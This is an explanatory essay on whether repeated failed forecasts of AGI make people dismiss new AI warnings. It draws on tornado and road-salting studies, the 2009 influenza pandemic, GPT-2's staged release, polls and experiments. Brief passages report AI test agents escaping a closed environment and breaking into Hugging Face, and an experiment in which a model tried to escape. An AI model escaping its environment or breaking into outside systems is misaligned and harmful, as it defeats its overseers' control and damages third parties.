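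Davidson used four reference classes to estimate how hard AGI should have looked in 1956. The first was a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. If AI took the same time, AGI would arrive in 2031. But the list contains only successes, so his estimates from this class run from an optimistic 1 in 50 for the first year to a conservative 1 in 300. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society. Assuming this has happened twice in history, he put the chance below 1 in 130 a year. His third class was famous mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Finally, he considered how many transformative technologies scientists were trying to build in 2020. Few could realistically arrive within a decade, which again suggested a chance below 1 in 100. Davidson calls all four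 arguments fairly weak.

A better way to judge today's forecasts is to ask why the old ones failed and whether the new ones have the same fault. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only a lot of work from progress that needs a new idea. People are reasonably good at predicting the first kind. Video games, for example, usually come out late but not absurdly late. Nobody can say when a new idea will arrive, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many of the people whose AI forecasts failed, including Moravec, assumed that enough computing power would produce intelligence, without arguing that no new idea was needed.

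The same test applies to today's claims. A forecast that a model will score 10% higher next year mostly assumes that familiar methods will keep working, but a forecast that AI will soon do all intellectual work assumes that those methods, or others found in time, can supply every ability AI still lacks. Unless the speaker gives a reason to believe this, the forecast has the same weakness as Moravec's, however impressive the latest scores are. If the speaker does give a reason, listeners have to judge it on its merits, because the record of failed forecasts doesn't show whether it is sound.

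### Debates that take place before the event

People will debate whether AGI is coming only until it arrives, and until then every forecast of its arrival that has come due will have failed. Suppose someone had announced every year since 1956 that AGI would arrive within five years, and that it actually arrives in 2030. In October 2026, a critic would find that all 65 announcements from 1956 to 2020 had failed. The critic would find the same 65 failures if AGI were going to arrive in 2130 instead, so the unbroken run of failures doesn't help tell the two cases apart. The number of years that have passed without AGI does count against an early arrival, and Laplace's rule and Davidson's model both use that number.

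A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that the existence of the debate is a reason to expect AGI soon. If the number of people interested in the question keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever takes an interest will do so during the last doubling. An interested person with no other information about whether they came early or late should then think there is an even chance that AGI is at most one doubling away.

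But the computing association's AI group was doubling in size every few years in the 1970s, so a member who reasoned this way in 1978 would have expected AGI soon. The commenter could answer that the argument always misleads the minority who come early, but nobody can tell from growing interest whether they are in that minority. Interest in AI also grew during the expert-systems boom, which ended without AGI.

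## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

People may react to failed forecasts more or less strongly than the evidence justifies. The best evidence on how they react comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and check afterwards what happened.

A warning is a hit if the event follows and a false alarm if it doesn't. When forecasters issue no warning, the result is a miss if the event happens and a correct silence if it doesn't. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms, so it leaves out misses and correct silences. Forecasters can usually lower it by warning only when they are very confident, but they will then miss more events.

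*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of US tornado warnings over a recent five-year period were false alarms. Many forecasters worry that the public will stop taking shelter as a result.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Warnings that are wrong three times out of four, or even more often, can still be worth acting on. Suppose protection costs $1, the loss it prevents is $20, and each warning carries a 10% chance of the event. Under the cost-loss rule, people should act when the chance of the event exceeds the cost divided by the loss, which here is 5%. Acting on ten warnings costs $10 and prevents a loss of $20 on average, although typically nine of the ten are false. Even ten false alarms in a row wouldn't show that the forecaster had made a mistake, since that would happen about 35% of the time.

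The rule assumes that people keep responding. In this example, each warning is worth 1 on average to someone who obeys it: a 10% chance of saving 20, minus the cost of 1. Someone who gives up after three false alarms loses that benefit on the remaining seven warnings. If false alarms make people give up, a forecaster has to count that loss against each false alarm.

The volcano study *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* applies the same reasoning to Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. In a retrospective test, a computer forecast would have raised 40 false alarms for that eruption but cut losses by about 90%. Each false alarm would have meant little more than temporarily closing the trails and the summit. But the calculation assumes that officials and hikers would have taken the forty-first alarm as seriously as the first. The 90% figure is also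 based on a single eruption, which is weak evidence.

### Electric shocks and salted roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Their bodily signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. People do seem to fear a threat less after a false alarm, but they may still take precautions.

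LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured people's behavior in an experiment that LeClerc (2014) describes in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students at the University of Washington each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in game money. Not salting them cost $5,000 if it froze and nothing otherwise, so by the cost-loss rule the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

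Most of the students received advice from a computer aid. The researchers set the aid to recommend salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The last column of the table gives the cost of following the aid every night.

| Aid's threshold | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | False alarm ratio | Total cost |
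|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 38 | 0 | 4 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 16 | 29 | 2 | 13 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 12 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 7 | 8 | 11 | 34 | 53% | $70,000 |

The aid with the lowest false alarm ratio was the most expensive to follow because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. The aid that used the cost-loss threshold was the cheapest, even though nearly two-thirds of its recommendations were false alarms.

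The researchers scored the 354 students they analysed on how often they agreed with the aid. A score of 1.00 meant that a student agreed only as often as students who never saw the advice. Students with the 20% aid scored 1.16 and those with the 10% aid scored 1.05, so between these two groups, more false alarms went with less compliance. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers called this the first evidence from a controlled experiment that they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and described the effect as moderate. But students with the 40% aid, which gave the fewest false alarms, scored only 1.00, and LeClerc suspects that the aid's misses made them less willing to follow it.

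The experiment also tested Roulston and Smith's idea of warning only above the cost-loss threshold. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Telling students the chance of freezing along with the recommendation did help. Among students whose aid used the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Their trust also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance.

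All four false alarm ratios were between 53% and 68%, so the experiment didn't test how people would treat a system that was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The students also saw the result of every decision immediately, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

### Hurricanes and tornadoes

Studies of real warnings disagree. In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran prompted evacuations of the South Carolina coast about two months apart, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Dow (1998) explained in a talk that she and Susan Cutter had used the two storms to study whether residents responded differently the second time. Trainor and colleagues note in their literature review that Dow and Cutter found no cry-wolf effect. Residents seemed to decide based on how much risk they would personally tolerate, and felt that official warnings didn't account for their own situation.

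There were only two warnings, and they were unusual false alarms. The hurricanes struck the neighbouring state, so residents had no reason to think the forecasters had invented the danger. LeClerc cites a study of drivers' warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could tell what had caused them.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) went with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more expected injuries. These differences are large, but the data don't record what people did when they heard the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may have something else in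 common that makes tornadoes deadlier.

Simmons and Sutter found that longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. They therefore thought forecasters couldn't reduce casualties by trading one for the other, and did not conclude that forecasters should issue fewer warnings. Since 2012 American forecasters have made that trade, issuing fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes and giving shorter notice. Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms when he spoke to The Christian Science Monitor for *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

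Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, and compared their answers with each county's false alarm ratio over about three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that they had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 39% lower.

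Yet people had little idea what the false alarm ratio was. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most areas had ratios above 50%. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual ratio didn't predict people's impression of it, and their impression didn't predict whether they acted.

Trainor and colleagues describe their finding as the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarm ratios affect protective behaviour, but they urge caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. A bigger problem is that the 804 participants came from just 17 places, so there were at most 17 different ratios to compare. If people in a few of those places had some other reason not to take shelter, that reason alone could have produced the result.

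Lim and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger sample. The actual false alarm ratio in respondents' counties didn't predict whether they said they had taken action after a warning. The data came from four online surveys of 4,162 people across 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. About a quarter of the respondents lived in mobile homes, which offer little protection from tornadoes. The actual ratio averaged 87 to 88%, but respondents put it at 39%. As in the telephone study, their estimates were unrelated to the actual ratio.

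This study is unlikely to have missed a real effect because its sample was too small. Trainor and colleagues found that the odds of acting fell by 18% for every ten-point increase in the ratio, whereas the margins of error in this study make a fall of more than about 6% unlikely.

People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted on a tornado warning, which Lim and colleagues call puzzling. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely are more likely both to take shelter and to notice when no tornado comes. But a smaller study of students in Nebraska by Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter.

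### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from whether people notice false alarms. In the road-salting game, a student who had paid for salt saw straight away that the night had stayed mild. The National Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false, so residents have to work it out. Someone who sheltered during a storm may never learn whether a tornado touched down ten miles away. So we might expect a cry-wolf effect to be clearer in the laboratory than in a survey.

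That explanation makes Trainor and colleagues' finding harder to understand, because the ratio seemed to affect what people did but not what they believed. People may learn from repeated experience without being able to estimate the ratio, as a driver can slow down at a dangerous junction without knowing its accident rate. Or the finding may result from the small number of places in the study.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone survey, 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few spoke of being lied to. Some thought of a siren test, and one respondent said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. People in two towns with the same false alarm ratio could therefore have very different opinions of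 their forecasters.

The studies also measured different responses. Trainor and colleagues asked about something people had done in the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues relied on memories that could be much older. Lim and colleagues also asked how a false alarm would affect people's future behaviour, and 58% agreed they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, and 38% said they would second-guess the warning.

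Looking for more information can be dangerous when there is little time. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where sirens meant to warn of a dam failure have repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that if the siren sounded now, she would panic but wait to find out whether it was real, though she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision. A survey that measured only whether she took the siren seriously would not detect this delay.

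The studies suggest that false alarms can make people less likely to respond, but that the effect is usually much smaller than in the fable, where everyone stops coming. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues and by Trainor and colleagues, false alarms and demographic factors together explained less than 20% of the variation in whether people acted. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the Weather Service. Lim and colleagues recommend that forecasters issue a tornado warning when they are unsure whether to do so.

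### How claims about AGI differ

The cost-loss rule applies to AGI as well as to tornadoes. The research also suggests that the record of AI forecasts may matter less to the public than the failures people have noticed. It is much less clear whether the cry-wolf effect would be the same size for AGI.

Even when 74% of tornado warnings are false alarms, about one in four is right, and people in tornado country see the damage on the news. Nobody has ever seen a correct announcement that AGI is about to arrive, so nothing offsets the failures. This could make the cry-wolf effect stronger for AGI than for any weather warning. One reason for doubt is that about 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning in the past five years had been false, and the false alarm ratio still didn't predict how people responded. That finding may not apply to AGI, though,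 because those people already knew that tornadoes exist.

Most claims about AGI also don't set a date by which they can be judged false. People who hear that AGI is "a few years" away have to decide for themselves when the claim has failed. One listener may count it as a false alarm after two years, while another may still be waiting after ten.

Each of the weather studies concerns a single source of warnings or advice. One agency issues every American tornado warning, and one computer aid gave all the advice in the game, so people who trusted it less after a false alarm were judging the source that had raised it. Claims about AGI come from academics, company executives, campaigners and novelists, many of whom are unconnected. Listeners may still treat them as one source, but none of these studies tested whether one speaker's false alarms make people ignore another speaker.

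The time between warnings also differs greatly. The students made 60 decisions in one session, and Bertha and Fran were two months apart. More than half a century separates Simon's and Minsky's forecasts from today's, and most people now hearing that AGI is near weren't adults when the early deadlines passed. If they know about those failures, it's because someone told them. Breznitz's volunteers became less afraid after experiencing a cancelled threat themselves. Hearing that other people were misled is different, and its effect may depend mostly on who tells the story.

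### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The National Weather Service doesn't earn more when it issues a warning, whereas many of the people who say that AGI is near work for companies that sell AI. The closest case in public health is the 2009 influenza pandemic, when critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the threat in a way that benefited drug companies.

WHO declared an H1N1 pandemic in June 2009. Governments bought large amounts of vaccine and antiviral drugs. The illness turned out to be mild for most people, and several countries were left with millions of doses they didn't need. In June 2010 the British Medical Journal and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had also done paid work for companies that made influenza drugs. The same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe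 complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

Critics also objected that, shortly before the declaration, WHO had removed from its website a description of a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". It looked to them as though WHO had changed the definition so that a mild virus would qualify. WHO replied that its formal criteria had always depended on how far a new virus spread, not on how many people it killed.

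In 2011, a committee of outside experts led by Harvey Fineberg reported on WHO's conduct. It found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. The secrecy had made the suspicion hard to answer, because outsiders could not check whether the advisers had links to the industry.

By WHO's criteria the declaration was correct, since a new virus did spread around the world. Many people remember it as a false alarm because they expected something far worse. The death toll remained uncertain for years. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but in 2012 Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed roughly 284,000 people in its first year, about fifteen times as many.

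The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because WHO had no vaccine to sell and the alleged conflict of interest lay with its advisers, whereas an AI executive's own company can profit from the belief that AGI is near. But a claim about AGI could easily lead to the same kind of dispute. If a company announced AGI under its own definition and daily life changed little, the company could say its forecast was correct while much of the public saw another false alarm.

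## Have warnings about AI been dismissed because earlier ones failed?

In late 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose told a panel at the New York Times's DealBook Summit that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Roose thought this was already happening, but Gary Marcus fears it for the future. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus writes that exaggeration may leave us in a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". Most of his essay makes nearly the opposite complaint, that powerful people believed the "doomers", his term for people who expect AI to end in disaster. He argues that the doomers wanted to slow AI down, but by announcing that it would soon change the world, they gave its makers free publicity and helped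 persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on it. His example is a dispute between Amodei and Pete Hegseth, who runs the American military. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without a human in control, and Hegseth signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

Warnings can backfire like this only if people listen to them. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" behind Hegseth's aggression, and he doesn't show that officials got their opinion of AI from doomers rather than from the companies or their products. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the boom more simply, saying that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Warnings could still have added to the excitement later. But if Marcus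 is right about Washington, officials there did not ignore claims that AGI was near.

### The search for a failed prediction of catastrophe

The essayist Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes with approval, says the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". Soon after Roose's remark, a writer worried about AI had searched for such forecasts and published the results on a forum for effective altruists.

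The writer checked several people who had accused safety advocates of crying wolf, including Roose, a Forbes columnist and some social media users. None of them cited a failed prediction of catastrophe, though some had treated calls for regulation as predictions. The best-known appeals of 2023 were an open letter asking for a six-month pause, a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and an article by Yudkowsky in Time. None gave a date for the disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that he expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

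Next the writer asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. No reply met this standard, but some pointed to embarrassing mistakes. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a rough measure of the computing used. It thought such models might threaten humanity if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers didn't intend. Developers would have to stop work on, or even withdraw, any model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already let anyone download Llama 2-70B, a model above the lower limit, and it had done no such harm. The writer calls the limit a mistake that adds to the impression of false alarms, but not a failed prediction.

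One reply was closer to what the writer wanted. It claimed that the protest group StopAI had once said every model above 10<sup>23</sup> operations risked sudden extinction, had demanded that companies delete them all, and had later removed this from its website. The writer couldn't confirm the story but found it believable, and asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

Readers of the article sometimes disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. One reader, a researcher, complained that a popular social-media account had implied that his team caught an AI model trying to escape in real use, when the team had set up the situation as an experiment. Another reader looked up the post and found that it repeated the researcher's own words almost exactly, omitting only the description of the experiment.

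The search was limited, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers already agreed that AI was dangerous. Its narrow standard also excluded missed dates for AGI itself, such as the one set by Yudkowsky's institute, and warnings too vague to be proven wrong. The writer admits that people have every right to distrust predictions of a disaster that can be put off forever, and says it will be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI able to disempower humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035.

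Even a perfect search couldn't refute Roose, because he was talking about what people believe. Americans in tornado country know very little about how many of their warnings were false, and the public probably knows even less about AI forecasts. Someone who has heard talk of extinction for three years and seen a new chatbot every few months may feel that somebody cried wolf, even if nobody predicted that those chatbots would kill people. Proposals for strict rules can leave the same impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has mocked this reaction with a version of the fable in which people who can't see a wolf object to posting a boy to watch the sheep and call the proposal itself crying wolf.

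### GPT-2, the model "too dangerous to release"

Several people answered the request on Twitter by citing GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs in passable English. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the full one because of possible "malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and abusive or fake posts on social media. OpenAI said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment.

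The headlines were less careful, with Wired calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public" and the Guardian reporting that it might be "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned fake text, so people who now list it among false alarms about the end of the world are misremembering it. It is harder to say whether the actual warning was a false alarm. The lack of misuse by November is weak evidence that it was, because OpenAI had withheld the most capable version until then. Later models did bring the kind of harm it described. A Prospect essay that is scornful about extinction still lists disinformation and the pollution of public information with "slop" among the dangers of AI. So OpenAI seems to have been right about the kind of harm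 but to have expected it from too early a model. The delay also did little damage, since it only left other researchers without the full version for nine months. By the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of preventing serious abuse could have justified that.

In 2019 OpenAI could point only to what someone might do with its model, but in July 2026 agents it was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Critics argued about who was to blame, since they couldn't say that nothing had happened. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had mistakenly left the agents a route to the internet. She thinks the operators could have shut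 the system down at any time if they had been paying attention. The dispute is over whether the incident shows that AI is dangerous or that the engineers were careless, and the record of old forecasts is not relevant to it.

### Coxon's resignation and the sceptics

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic two months after that attack. He had spent three years working on the first stage of training models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His posts on X anticipated some of the objections. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as writing that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him, as did Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who said he was writing in a personal capacity.

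Coxon was more specific in the interviews that followed, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but that he feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Because he said "could", it would be only weak evidence against him if things were still under control at the end of 2027, though many listeners would probably count his warning as a false alarm.

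Critics of the warning gave several reasons for rejecting it. The table compares three articles.

| Article | Failed predictions | Commercial motive | Lack of evidence | Distraction from present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | A main argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ball | In the line under the headline | Not the whole explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Prospect | Early AI forecasts only | Yes, as part of the industry's power | Not the main point | Yes |

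Jones comes closest to dismissing Coxon because earlier warnings failed. In an article that lists old predictions about subjects from spam to Mars, he says that hype "dilutes our judgment" and that he can no longer tell a real catastrophe from a company about to sell shares. But he also has objections that don't depend on old predictions. He complains that Coxon gave hardly any detail about how AI would kill people, and that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. The second complaint goes too far, because OpenAI's figures on its research agents, published two days before Coxon resigned, are evidence that AI has begun to help build AI, though they don't show that the process will escape control.

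Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger both meant what they wrote, but objects that they gave so little support for it. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that ends in extinction, he brought up the Hugging Face attack, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Ball also finds it odd that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%. Although the line under the headline says that most predictions by people in AI "have been wrong", Ball challenges Coxon's and Hubinger's claims by criticizing their reasoning.

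Prospect cites the early forecasts of thinking machines and the long wait for a computer chess champion to argue that the field has always misunderstood the human mind, rather than that its forecasts fail. Prospect's main objection is to who counts as an expert. It argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate for years, so journalists defer to anyone who works in the industry and label its critics sceptics.

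Other opponents questioned the motive. Michael Burry had called the push to slow down self-serving. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026), a Czech report, describes a recurring objection that companies stress the risks to stand out from competitors or to shape new regulation in their own favour. It also reports that many researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, some at zero, because they don't think AI is developing in a way that fits the sudden leap in ability he fears. According to Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, some supporters of fast AI development saw the resignation as part of an organised plan to bring in stricter rules.

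Writers raised the same objections in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a Nature editorial from that year that told people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI was already causing harm, and a Washington Post article that called the risk "purely hypothetical". According to the paper, neither based its argument on failed predictions. If past failures were driving the dismissals, writers should emphasize them more as they accumulate. They were more prominent in 2026, at least in Jones and in Ball's subheading, but a handful of articles can't establish a trend, and the writers' other reasons have barely changed.

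All three articles in the table also complain that people were too ready to believe the warning. The writers may themselves be deaf to warnings in Roose's sense, but they don't describe the public that way. Prospect reports with dismay that the presenter of the BBC's Newsnight could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Ball is exasperated with Senator Bernie Sanders for saying that one would have to be a "moron" not to listen to the experts. Jones wants journalists to stop repeating round numbers.

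### What people in power did

According to Newsit, AI researchers had been sounding alarms for years, but none had caused as much concern as quickly as Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February 2026 with a letter about a world in peril. If every warning that isn't followed by disaster weakens the next, Coxon should have had less effect than Sharma, especially as Coxon was more junior. But the attack on Hugging Face came between the two resignations and, according to Computertrends, prompted several thousand employees of AI laboratories to sign an open letter asking for a managed slowdown. Prospect suggests that Coxon's posts were the last straw for people who were already uneasy. The two cases therefore can't show how much the earlier alarms mattered.

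Within days the heads of rival laboratories agreed that development should slow down. Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, called for federal action. Newsit reports that Trump himself said a strong and smart president was the only safeguard the country needed, while China dismissed the American executives' fears as scaremongering. By 20 September the demands had produced little, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

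A government that fails to act on a warning may still believe it. Trump said he rejected a ban because America should lead the AI race, and someone could hold that view while fully believing Coxon's warning. Coxon says this is roughly the position inside Anthropic, where people understand the danger but think someone less careful will win if they stop.

### What the polls show

Most Americans seem to take the possibility of disaster seriously. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In a more bluntly worded Politico poll of 13–15 September, reported in Blaze Media's *Poll*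 (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent favoured a pause and 31% opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. People can distrust the source of a warning and still heed it, as with tornado sirens, and some may fear AI more because they distrust the people building it.

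It is less clear that Coxon changed many minds. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities of likely voters in both parties already favoured mandatory safety standards, and that 86% favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These figures come from the institute's own summary. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, though with 1,277 respondents the rise could be chance. In the same poll, 69% had followed the news about a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, so the warning had at least reached them.

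Comparisons over longer periods fit the cry-wolf account badly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings without a catastrophe, so if that experience made people less worried, concern should have fallen in both. The gap between them suggests that politics had more influence than the forecasters' record. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry about AI was also growing in Britain in September 2026.

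The failure of old forecasts did not stop many Americans from expecting AGI soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 national survey in which the median guess was that AGI was two years away. That figure excludes people who answered "never", who might include those made most skeptical by past hype. Respondents also put "human-level" AI five years away, longer than their estimate for AGI, so many of them were probably unsure what AGI meant.

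Polls like these can exaggerate how much people care. It is easy to tell an interviewer that one is concerned, and hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. Someone can believe the warning and still give it little thought, which is closer to complacency than to the cry-wolf effect.

### Experiments on warnings

Experiments can show whether a warning changes people's minds, because researchers randomly choose who receives it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits,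 and a control group read nothing.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects were modest, and nobody measured how long they lasted. But in 2024, after nearly seventy years of failed forecasts, a few headlines still moved adults' views toward the warning.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly examined the claim, made in all three sceptical articles, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the third experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms more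 likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no survey of individuals can settle whether the attention of governments and funders shifts.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the predicted timing of job losses from AI affects how people respond. In March 2024, they had 2,440 American adults read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from nurses to software engineers. Different groups read that this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs. The researchers suggest that the later date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. None of the dates changed support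 for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

This is the closest the experiments come to showing that people resist claims of imminent change, but the evidence is weak. A significant effect for 2060 and none for 2026 doesn't mean that the two effects differed reliably, and with about 600 people in each group a small difference could easily be chance. Menon and Zhang didn't ask participants how credible the forecasts seemed. Even if participants did find 2026 hard to believe, they may have been thinking of how slowly their own employers change rather than of failed AI predictions like Herbert Simon's. The forecast was also about jobs, and people might react differently to a warning that their lives were at risk.

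No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of past failures on how people respond to new warnings, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could give half the participants a short account of failed forecasts, from Simon's twenty-year forecast to Musk's forecast for 2025, and give the other half an unrelated text. Half of each group would then read a warning like Coxon's. If past failures make people dismiss warnings, the warning should raise concern less among those who had just read about the failures. A third group could read the same account with added forecasts that underestimated AI progress, to test whether people respond to the whole record or only to the part that critics usually quote.

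## Are AI companies' claims about imminent AGI marketing?

Critics of the September 2026 warnings cited the companies' commercial interests about as often as failed forecasts. AI companies have an obvious commercial reason to promise AGI soon. Several critics argue that the companies also profit from the idea that their products might kill everyone, though it is less obvious how they would.

### What companies gain

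The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's growing power, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will eventually solve nearly every problem, almost any expense or harm involved in building it seems justified. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On this reasoning, more data centres are the best hope for the climate because they bring AGI closer. The institute objects that people who proposed technical fixes for social problems in the past at least had to show how the fix would work.

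AI companies can make a more effective pitch by saying that AGI is near. Investors who expect AGI in three years have more reason to buy in now than those who expect it in fifty. Customers have a reason to start using the product before their competitors do, and researchers have a reason to join while the most important work is unfinished. Governments may hold back on regulation for fear that another country will develop AGI first. According to the AI Now Institute, the Biden and Trump administrations both helped American firms in this race, partly by not regulating them. The institute also reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a company that tells investors AGI is near is also telling them to expect enormous profits soon.

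The institute exaggerates how soon AI companies say AGI will arrive, though. It writes that they "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", but most of the dates that company leaders have forecast were two to ten years away.

### Can fear sell a product?

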